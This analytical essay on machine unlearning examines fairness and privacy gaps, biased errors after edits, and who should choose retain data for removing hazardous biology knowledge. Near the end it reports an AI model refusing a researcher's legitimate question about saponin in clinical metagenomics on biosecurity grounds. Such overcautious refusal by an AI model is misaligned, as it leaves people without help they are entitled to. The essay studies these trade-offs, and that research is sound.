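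Gradient ascent has a small gap partly because it made the model forget so little. A small gap can also mean that a model has stopped being useful. When Orsingher and colleagues trained Qwen to answer "I don't know" about adults with low net worth, the gap fell to 0.04, but the model answered only 17% of the questions about people whose information it was meant to keep. The gaps also vary a lot between models. For the same group, SimNPO's gap was 6.6 on Qwen and 25.2 on Idefics3-8B.

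FAUN, the method Orsingher and colleagues propose, takes a retain example, shifts its activations towards those of a person to forget, and trains the model to give the retain example's answer anyway. Activations typical of that person then no longer lead to the person's details. Before the shift, FAUN removes the directions in which the forget set as a whole stands out, because these probably represent the group these people share. Without that step, the parity gap was 23.3 instead of 0.2, while retention was almost the same and forgetting was slightly better.

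All the methods tested also damaged general ability with images, which would affect everyone who uses the model for tasks that FAIRGET doesn't cover. On MME, a standard test, Qwen's perception score fell from 1,462 to between 855 and 1,276, and its cognition score from 672 to between 246 and 486. Orsingher and colleagues attribute this to a retain set that contains only FAIRGET's own data.

### Errors about people after an edit

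Locality tests count every unwanted change equally, whoever it affects. Halevy, Sotnikova and colleagues (2024) broke these changes down by race, region of origin and sex in *Flex Tape Can't Fix That*. Their dataset has 3,516 edits to facts about people, such as native language or citizenship. For each edit, they tested the model on other people for whom the new answer was already true. If an edit changed a Dutch engineer's native language to English, for example, they checked whether the model became less confident that Barack Obama's native language is English.

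After MEND edited one person's citizenship in GPT-J, the model became less confident about the citizenship of Black people from African countries and East Asian people from Asian countries. People from North America were less affected, whatever their race. When Halevy and colleagues used MEMIT on five models, confidence fell most often for Black, East Asian and Jewish people.

Minorities do not always bear the larger losses. Fine-tuning did the most damage to facts about people from North America and Europe, and with MEMIT, several models' confidence fell more for facts about men than for facts about women. Even in Mistral-instruct, the most affected model, confidence fell in only about a third of the combinations of race and type of fact. The tests are in English, and the edited facts are mostly about white men because they come from CounterFact.

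The results are more worrying for the person whose record changes. After an edit to someone's gender, GPT-J's accuracy on that person's field of work fell from 24% to 7% with MEMIT and to 2% with MEND. One edited model described the physicist Arthur Schawlow as "a female cat". Three annotators compared 252 pairs of descriptions that GPT-J wrote before and after MEMIT edits. They found more sexism after changes of gender, mostly from male to female, and more xenophobia after changes of citizenship.

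Halevy and colleagues point out that a transgender woman who wants a model to describe her correctly would need this kind of edit. The same update could also stop the model from stating her profession correctly, and a locality test that covers only facts about other people would not detect that error.

All of these experiments measure what a model gets wrong about people, but none tests whether Black users or women get worse answers to their own questions after unlearning.

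### Rare data that stays in the model

For some people, the harm is instead that the model keeps too much about them. Wei, Li and colleagues (2025) argue in *Underestimated Privacy Risks for Minority Populations in Large Language Model Unlearning* that tests on randomly chosen data underestimate how much information about unusual people remains after unlearning, because models memorise rare examples more strongly.

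One study used Enron emails, in which the Houston area code 713 appears 135,307 times and the Allentown code 484 only once. It compared unlearning on three forget sets: random emails with phone numbers, the same emails with the area code changed to the rarest one, and real emails with rare codes. Only the area code differs between the first two sets, so comparing them isolates the effect of rarity.

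To measure what remained, they used attacks that try to tell whether a text was in the training data. AUC is an attack's success rate at telling such texts from new ones, with 0.5 for guessing. The leakage score is

$$\frac{\mathrm{AUC}_{\text{unlearned}} - \mathrm{AUC}_{\text{retrained}}}{\mathrm{AUC}_{\text{retrained}}}$$

A score of zero means that the attack does no better than on a retrained model. For GPT-2, one attack gave these scores:

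| Model | Random emails | Same emails, rarest code | Real emails with rare codes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 0.190 | 0.283 | 0.340 |
| After SCRUB | 0.167 | 0.251 | 0.321 |
| After gradient ascent | 0.089 | 0.140 | 0.127 |

Leakage was at least 20% higher for the rare data in most cases across methods, attacks and datasets, with some exceptions on Llama 2. This gap existed before unlearning, and the methods failed to close it.

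"Minority" here means any rare data. An Allentown phone number is a poor indicator of race or income, so the results apply to a demographic minority only if its data are also rare and the model memorises them in the same way. If so, unlearning such data more forcefully could remove them more fully, but would probably also do more damage to the model's performance on similar data. Members of a small community could then lose privacy if unlearning is weak and useful answers if it is strong.

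### A parallel from text filters

Filters for training data provide a separate reason to check who bears the losses. Two studies found filters that affected some groups more than others, even though the rules for removing text didn't mention any group. In 2021, Jesse Dodge and colleagues examined the list of banned words used to filter C4, a large collection of cleaned web pages. The list removed about 42% of documents in African American English and 32% of those in Hispanic-aligned English, but only about 6% of those in white-aligned English. It also removed many harmless pages that mentioned gay or lesbian people. In 2022, Suchin Gururangan and colleagues found that a quality filter modelled on the one used for GPT-3 favoured school newspapers from wealthier, better educated and more urban areas.

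The parallel with unlearning is limited. These findings are counts of documents that a filter removed or preferred, so they mostly concern who wrote the text and whom it describes. They don't measure what users lost. A list of offensive words also overlaps with dialect, which a list of virology terms probably doesn't.

A virology blocklist could still affect some places more than others, because ordinary reporting on an outbreak uses the same terms as research on the virus. The blocklist that O'Brien and colleagues used includes "microcephaly", a birth defect that became widely known through the Zika epidemic in Brazil. Such a blocklist might remove a lot of local health reporting from the regions an epidemic hit hardest. Nobody seems to have counted the removed documents by country, though anyone with the list and the original web pages could do it.

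## Who should choose retain data, and by what rule

RMU left the tax adviser with almost the same model as before and the virology student with a much worse one. We can measure each loss, but we can't measure how much one person should lose for the safety of others. Anyone who chooses retain data makes that judgment, even if they chose the text only because it was convenient.

### Why the choice is a value judgment

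Philosophers of science have argued about a similar problem since the mid-twentieth century. In *The Scientist qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments* (1953), Richard Rudner argued that because evidence never proves a hypothesis completely, a scientist who accepts one must decide that the evidence is strong enough. How strong it needs to be depends on how serious a mistake would be. We would want far more evidence that a drug contains no lethal dose of a poison than that a batch of belt buckles has no defects. Carl Hempel later named the risk of wrongly accepting or rejecting a hypothesis "inductive risk".

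The hypothesis in an unlearning paper is usually that the changed model is still useful. If researchers wrongly accept this hypothesis, people get bad answers from a model they trust. Wrongly rejecting it may lead researchers to abandon a method that would have made the model safer. A team that worries mainly about the second mistake may accept a fall of only one point on MMLU as enough evidence that the model is still useful, but a virology teacher would need much more evidence.

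Heather Douglas argues in *Inductive Risk and Values in Science* (2000) that scientists take such risks when they choose a method, decide which data are sound and interpret the results, long before they accept a conclusion. Her examples come from research on whether dioxin, a toxic pollutant, causes cancer. One study gave each dose to 50 female rats, too few to detect a dose that causes cancer in an extra 1% of animals. Treating the lowest dose as safe may endanger the public, while assuming that no dose is safe may lead to needlessly strict regulation. Countries that assumed a safe dose set limits about 100 times higher than countries that didn't, such as the United States.

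With 100 questions in an MMLU subject, as with 50 rats in a group, a small loss can't be distinguished from noise. Douglas also observes that researchers usually take their significance level from their field's custom or their software, without weighing false positives against false negatives. WikiText became the usual retain set in much the same way.

*The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025) applies this argument to machine learning, using a challenge to predict people's life outcomes in which scores were low. If researchers wrongly conclude that such outcomes are hard to predict, policy may be less effective than it could be. The opposite mistake may lead governments to waste money on prediction systems that don't work. *Making Intelligence* (2022) warns that benchmarks and the methods built for them can reinforce each other, which makes an early choice hard to undo.

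Choosing retain data involves values more directly than these cases do. Inductive risk matters because scientists can be wrong. But a developer who knew exactly how every possible retain set would affect every user would still have to choose between a model that fails virology students and one that is slightly worse for everybody. Douglas notes that most people already accept a role for values in deciding how to use scientific knowledge. Someone could therefore reject Rudner's argument about hypotheses and still agree that choosing retain data is a value judgment.

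### Reporting the losses and leaving the decision to others

Jeffrey (1956), in *Valuation and Acceptance of Scientific Hypotheses*, replied to Rudner that scientists shouldn't accept or reject hypotheses at all. Suppose tests suggest a batch of polio vaccine is free of active virus. A doctor who wants to inoculate a child needs to be more certain of this than a vet who wants to inoculate a pet monkey, so no single verdict suits both. A scientist should give them the probability and let each decide.

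Researchers could report unlearning damage by publishing the loss in every subject and letting teachers and tax advisers draw their own conclusions. Rinberg and colleagues take almost this position. They "do not prescribe" what a good ripple curve looks like, because a flat curve could mean too much damage in one application and acceptable suppression in another. They aim to show the trade-offs to the people who have to weigh them.

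This is good advice for testing, but it has limits. Rudner had already objected that reporting a probability means accepting the hypothesis that the probability is correct. Jeffrey answered that scientists don't have to accept that hypothesis either, but he considered the objection one of the most serious difficulties for this view. Douglas raises a more practical objection, that the people who use a result never see the choices scientists made while producing it. For example, a health worker reading a ripple curve can't add the diseases that English Wikipedia leaves out.

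The reply doesn't work for training, because training needs weights. Suppose the retain data come from several groups of texts, such as general articles, virology lessons and questions in Bengali. The retain loss is then

$$L_r(\theta) = \sum_g w_g\; \mathbb{E}_{x \in D_g}\left[\ell_r(x;\theta)\right]$$

where $D_g$ is the data for group g, $w_g$ is that group's share of the retain set, and the shares add up to one. Every $w_g$ needs a value before the first training step. A retain set made only of WikiText gives Wikipedia articles a weight of one and everything else zero. Counting every available example equally isn't neutral either, because the weights then depend on how many examples of each kind someone happened to collect.

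The student and the tax adviser get the same model parameters, whereas the doctor and the vet can act differently on the same probability. Jeffrey also allowed for a scientist who makes a separate decision for each use. For unlearning, that would mean training several models for different people, but a developer who wants to keep hazardous knowledge from the public can't let everyone choose the one that retains the most knowledge.

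### The retrained model as a neutral standard

A developer could try to avoid weighing people's interests by imitating the model that would result from retraining without the forget set. The survey *Machine Unlearning* (2024) describes this as the common aim of unlearning methods. Given the training data and the forget set, the retrained model provides the standard for every question, including those nobody thought to test. If the retrained model can still answer questions about the surgeon's husband, the unlearned model should too.

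Using a retrained model as the standard only moves the decision to the choice of forget set, and for a whole subject such as hazardous biology, nobody has a retrained model to imitate. The standard also permits any harm that retraining would cause, such as the wide gap between men and women in the experiment with invented people. A comparison with retraining can show that a loss was avoidable, but it can't show that an unavoidable loss is acceptable.

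### The law

Some laws already separate information that people can have removed from information that others may use. *To Forget or Not?* (Tian, Liang and colleagues, 2024) uses these legal boundaries to build KnowUnDo, a benchmark that divides the knowledge about each book or person into a part to forget and a part to keep. For example, a model should forget where J. K. Rowling lives but remember her most representative work.

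| | To forget | To keep | Legal basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 books | Requests to revise or extend the text | Reviews, recommendations, basic information about the book, and works whose copyright has expired | US copyright law, including fair use |
| 60 invented authors | Parents, email and address | Name, genre, birth and awards | Privacy laws of California and the European Union |

The law has three advantages: it applies to every company, people can change it through elections and challenge its use in court, and a developer who follows it doesn't have to invent a moral theory.

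The statutes, however, don't contain this table. Tian and colleagues decided which details the public needs in order to understand an author's contribution, and GPT-4 wrote the questions, which they checked by hand. Courts judge fair use case by case, so a fixed list of permitted requests only approximates the law. The list for authors would also keep the surgeon's birth date, one of the facts she wants the model to forget. She could argue that she isn't a public figure, but somebody would have to rule on that.

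The law also covers only part of what a model has learned. No copyright or privacy statute determines how much introductory virology a model should retain after unlearning, for example. KnowUnDo's definition puts everything unrelated to the book or person under "otherwise" and requires the model to answer as before, which Tian and colleagues check with MMLU and four other general tests.

Experiments on KnowUnDo show that choosing retain data involves a tradeoff even when the law clearly separates what to forget from what to keep. Gradient ascent alone removed the right facts but also many that the model should have kept. Adding training on KnowUnDo's retain questions separated the two kinds of knowledge better than adding training on unrelated data, but it slightly lowered general performance.

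### Developers with subject experts

Developers can run the tests and pay experts for advice. Experts can make distinctions that no statute makes, such as which laboratory technique matters to an attacker and which to someone making a vaccine. In *Open Problems in Machine Unlearning for AI Safety*, Barez, Fu and colleagues (2025) expect developers to need several rounds to define what to remove, because new forms of a harmful ability keep turning up. They also think automated methods may need human oversight. A company with experts can revise its definitions and oversee these methods more easily than a legislature can.

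However, the developer chooses both the experts and the question they answer. Li and colleagues asked specialists what an attacker would need to know. If they had also asked virology teachers what students need to know, and spent a similar sum on the answers, introductory virology might have had its own retain data. A company also has a commercial reason to protect the subjects most of its customers ask about, and few customers ask about virology.

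### The person who asks for removal

The person who makes a request knows what harm they want to prevent, and in privacy cases they often have a legal right to ask. But they rarely know which texts the model learned the unwanted material from. *What to Forget in Unlearning?* (Jha, Allouah and colleagues, 2026) studies how to turn a request into training data, using CleanSlate, a benchmark that covers 4,616 hit songs and 50 books. The goal is to stop a model from reciting these works while preserving what it knows about them.

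Text from a well-known song can appear in many documents. Jha and colleagues found parts of *Never Gonna Give You Up* in at least 147 documents in one training collection. Its lyrics also appear elsewhere, including in a computer program, a newspaper article about a flash mob and a review of a sandwich. A song can also contain text from older works. About a fifth of *Red Terror* matched text in a collection older than the song, because the song quotes a poem from 1910. A request that a model stop reciting the song may therefore also affect its ability to recite the poem.

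They asked for the removal of 50 works at a time and compared four ways of choosing the forget text. Two used keyword search on different training collections, and one looked for exact matches. The fourth, a stress test, used the same passages the model would be tested on. A model counted as able to recite a passage if, given 100 characters, it assigned the next 100 a probability of at least 0.1%. The table shows averages over six models after unlearning with SimNPO.

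| How they chose the forget text | Requested passages lost | Other works' passages lost | Questions about the works | General tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keyword search, pretraining text | 21.4% | 23.4% | −1.1 points | −0.5 points |
| Keyword search, later training text | 20.5% | 26.1% | −1.5 points | −1.0 points |
| Exact matches | 21.6% | 26.2% | −1.2 points | −0.4 points |
| Test passages themselves | 99.4% | 86.3% | −6.5 points | −5.5 points |

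None of the four was selective. The result also depended on the unlearning method. On three of the models, SimNPO removed 10.5% of the requested passages when it used the forget texts from the first keyword search. UNDIAL removed 98.2% with the same texts, but it also removed 83.5% of the passages from other works.

Whether the third column shows damage is a matter of judgment. Jha and colleagues require the model to remain able to recite every work outside the request. Most of the books are out of copyright, but the songs are hits from 1970 to 2025, and a company might be glad if its model stopped reciting all of them. The fourth column is easier to interpret because people have a legitimate use for facts about a book or song. With the test passages as forget text, one model, Qwen3-8B, lost 21.9 points on questions about such facts.

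The requester also has a reason to remove too much. The surgeon's forget set includes a lawsuit that her former patients may have good reason to ask about. If she also chose the retain data, she could leave out everything related to the lawsuit and so remove more than she was entitled to.

An unusual alternative is to pay people to leave their data in the model. In *The Price of Ignorance*, Han, Feng and colleagues (2026) propose that a mobile network operator do this by offering its users a rising price. In simulations, this produced at least 99% of the total benefit of a scheme in which the operator knew everyone's preferences. Their analysis can include the accuracy that other users lose, but it treats that loss as depending only on the total amount of data removed, so it can't represent a loss that falls on virology students alone.

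### The people who lose answers

The people who use a model bear the losses, and they know what they ask it. Virology students, nurses and speakers of Bengali could write retain questions from their own work, covering needs that neither MMLU nor Wikipedia represents. Makovska, Fletcher and colleagues (2026) give another reason to involve users. In *Memory Undone*, they call forgetting "an act of governance", argue that erasure can silence people as well as protect them, and warn that removing the perspectives of underrepresented people can wrong them as sources of knowledge.

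Makovska and colleagues don't set out a procedure, and designing one isn't easy. Somebody has to decide which groups to consult. People often can't tell that a model has lost knowledge, so they may not complain. In a vote, people who never ask about viruses would outnumber those who do. A developer also can't keep everything users request, since attackers can make requests too. Ko and colleagues found that adding reported failures to the retain data may not repair them.

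Different people are suited to different parts of choosing retain data. When someone asks to have personal information removed, the law can define what they are entitled to have removed. For a hazardous subject, security experts can identify the danger, and people who teach or work in related fields can write the questions the model should still be able to answer. The developer would still have to decide how much each loss counts.

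### Three rules for weighing losses

Suppose unlearning could produce either of two models. Model A loses 26 points on one subject, which makes up 1% of all questions, and loses nothing on the others. RMU had roughly this effect on virology. Model B loses 2 points on every subject.

One rule weights each loss by how often people ask about the subject. Model A then loses 0.01 × 26 = 0.26 points on average and model B loses 2, so A is better. A second rule protects the group that loses most. If virology students ask about nothing else, they lose 26 points with A and 2 with B, so B is better. A third rule weights losses by what is at stake when an answer is wrong. Let a wrong answer in the rare subject matter s times as much as one elsewhere. The weighted losses are

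$$\text{A: } 0.01 \times 26\,s = 0.26\,s \qquad\qquad \text{B: } 0.99 \times 2 + 0.01 \times 2\,s = 1.98 + 0.02\,s$$

and they are equal when s = 8.25.

| Rule | Loss with A | Loss with B | Better model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight by use | 0.26 | 2 | A |
| Protect the group that loses most | 26 | 2 | B |
| Weight by stakes, s = 5 | 1.3 | 2.08 | A |
| Weight by stakes, s = 20 | 5.2 | 2.38 | B |

Weighting by use is practical because a company can calculate the weights from its logs. It serves the largest number of questions but gives little protection to anyone whose questions are rare. It also favours people whom the model already serves well. If Hindi speakers seldom use a model because its Hindi is poor, Hindi gets a small weight, and the model may become even worse at it.

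Protecting the group that loses most prevents a developer from sacrificing a small group for a tiny average gain. But the result depends on how people are grouped. If the developer counts all science students as one group, and 5% of their questions concern virology, that group loses only 1.3 points with A, and the rule now selects A. With very small groups, chance alone can produce a large apparent loss. "Worst-off" is also ambiguous. If a model scores 62 in English and 41 in Hindi, and unlearning lowers those scores by 10 and 5 points, English speakers lose more but Hindi speakers still end up with the worse model.

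This rule resembles the minimax criterion in decision theory, which is to choose the option whose worst possible result is least bad. Jeffrey called minimax extremely pessimistic as a general policy, because what happens in nature doesn't depend on what would help or hurt us, but he conceded that maximum caution is sometimes right. The charge of pessimism doesn't apply to model A, because its loss in virology is actual, not just possible, and students will get the worse answers as soon as the company releases it.

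Weighting by stakes comes closest to Rudner's argument, and it can treat a wrong dose as worse than a wrong film title. Someone has to put a number on how much worse, but the number can be rough. Jeffrey points out that a choice between two actions requires only ratios between differences in value. Here the developer needs to decide only whether a wrong answer about virology matters more than 8.25 times as much as an average wrong answer. People may agree on that even if they disagree about the exact number.

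A developer could also combine the rules by minimising the loss weighted by use and stakes while limiting how much any group may lose. A limit of 5 points would rule out A, however rarely people ask about virology. Setting the limit is another value judgment, but outsiders can understand and dispute it.

### The security case for broad removal

All three rules favor keeping knowledge close to the hazard. A security specialist could object that this defeats the purpose of unlearning. Barez and colleagues distinguish single pieces of knowledge from capabilities, which come from combining many pieces. After unlearning, a model might work out a dangerous chemical synthesis from the ordinary chemistry it kept, or rebuild a software exploit from basic programming concepts, even though each piece may be harmless by itself.

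If this is right, a retain set that protects introductory virology may also preserve the knowledge needed to recover what the developer removed. The better a model reasons, the less of this knowledge it is likely to need. RMU's damage to virology would then be part of the protection against misuse. The stakes also matter, because a biological attack could kill many people, while a student who gets a poor answer can open a textbook.

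This is a serious argument, but it doesn't justify removing every neighbour. An attacker needs all the pieces of a procedure, so removing one may be enough. Suppose one route to a weapon needs pieces A, B and C, and another needs A, D and E. Removing A blocks both routes, but if A is introductory virology, this also harms many students. Removing C and E also blocks both routes and may harm almost nobody. But the developer would have to know every route, and removing C and E fails if the model can infer C or an attacker can paste it into the prompt.

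Broad removal also has no obvious stopping point. Most dangerous chemistry depends on ordinary chemistry, and *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* (2024) calls removing all knowledge of high school chemistry "likely overbroad". Removing too much can also make a model less safe. Barez and colleagues warn that without detailed knowledge of security flaws, a model may fail to recognise and avoid them in new situations.

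They don't recommend broad removal themselves. They conclude that unlearning is better suited to removing specific data than to controlling capabilities, and that it should be one part of a wider system of safeguards. Their paper also doesn't measure how often a model can reconstruct the knowledge that was removed. The results on the 122 unpublished WMDP questions suggest that removing precursors also removes more sensitive knowledge, but answering those questions isn't the same as planning an attack. A direct test would be to unlearn the same hazard from two copies of a model, with introductory virology in the retain set for only one of them, and then compare how well each reconstructs a safe substitute for the dangerous procedure. Without such a test, nobody knows how much security improves when students lose the model's help with introductory virology.

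### Access to fuller models

A developer could offer the public a model with knowledge broadly removed and offer those who need that knowledge a model that keeps it. Li and colleagues proposed this in the WMDP paper. Barez and colleagues likewise argue that details of security flaws are crucial to professionals but need careful containment.

In 2026 OpenAI set up programmes of this kind for GPT-Rosalind, its life sciences model. OpenAI's *Strengthening societal resilience with Rosalind Biodefense* announced in May that vetted developers and US government partners could use the model for biodefence, public health and pandemic preparedness. Tech Times' *GPT-Rosalind Drug Discovery Update* (2026) reported in June that access had opened globally and that the drug company Novo Nordisk had joined. In October, OpenAI's *Bringing GPT-Rosalind to academic research labs* offered sponsored access to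 eligible academic laboratories. These programmes only parallel what Li and colleagues proposed, because GPT-Rosalind is a specialised model, not the version of a model from before unlearning.

Applicants to the October programme apply on behalf of a laboratory, which leaves out schoolteachers, doctors in small clinics and students at colleges without a research laboratory.

Vetting also affects which model to choose under some of the rules. Suppose half of those who ask about virology get a full model and the rest get model A. The average loss in the group falls from 26 points to 13, so A looks better under the first and third rules. Those who get A still lose 26 points, so it looks no better under the second rule.

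A model can wrongly refuse even an established researcher. bede.im's *Asking open models about molecular biology* (2026) describes a test that asked models how saponin, a soap-like substance, helps remove a patient's own cells from a sample in clinical metagenomics. This technique identifies the microbes in the sample by their DNA, after the patient's cells are removed. Claude Opus 5.5 refused on biosecurity grounds. The older Opus 5 answered, and a molecular biologist gave its report 75%. Two open-weight models, Kimi K3 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, got 85% at their highest effort settings.

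That test used one question and one grader, and the refusal came from a safeguard, not from unlearning. A company can lift a refusal for an approved user without changing the model, but after unlearning, that user would need a different copy of the model. The researcher got a better answer than Opus 5's by switching to an open model, and for questions of this kind an attacker could do the same whichever approach the company uses.

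### Publishing the choices

Rudner thought objectivity requires scientists to be precise about which value judgments they are making and which others they might have made, instead of hiding their judgments or pretending to have none. More recently, Makovska and colleagues have similarly argued that forgetting should be intentional, transparent and accountable. Jha and colleagues want researchers to evaluate the whole path from a request to the forget set and the changed model, instead of treating the forget set as given. The same reasoning applies to the retain set.

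Most of this reporting would take little work. A developer could state where the retain data came from, which alternatives it rejected and why, how it weighted the groups, and which score it used to pick the final model. It could also publish losses by subject and language as well as the average, and list the groups whose knowledge it did not test.

The WMDP paper is a fair test of how much disclosure would help, because Li and colleagues published nearly everything it would require, including the fall in the virology score. Many later researchers still used WikiText as retain data and reported only the average MMLU score, so disclosure gives critics evidence but doesn't make researchers choose differently.

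A limit on losses outside the target would have more force if developers committed to it before training. A company could announce that no subject outside the target may lose more than 5 points, and list those subjects. RMU would have failed that test on Zephyr-7B if the list had included virology. If the list had left virology out, teachers could have objected before the model was released. Douglas's point about choices that never reach the public supports publishing the limit first, because a developer who sets it after seeing the results can always set it just above the largest loss.

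Some details should stay private, because a full list of personal requests would expose the people who made them and a precise description of the removed biology might help an attacker. An outside auditor could check these details in confidence while the company publishes the categories and the losses. The company could also publish who wrote the retain questions and in which languages, without revealing anything about the surgeon. Bengali-speaking patients at her hospital could then see whether anyone had written questions in Bengali.
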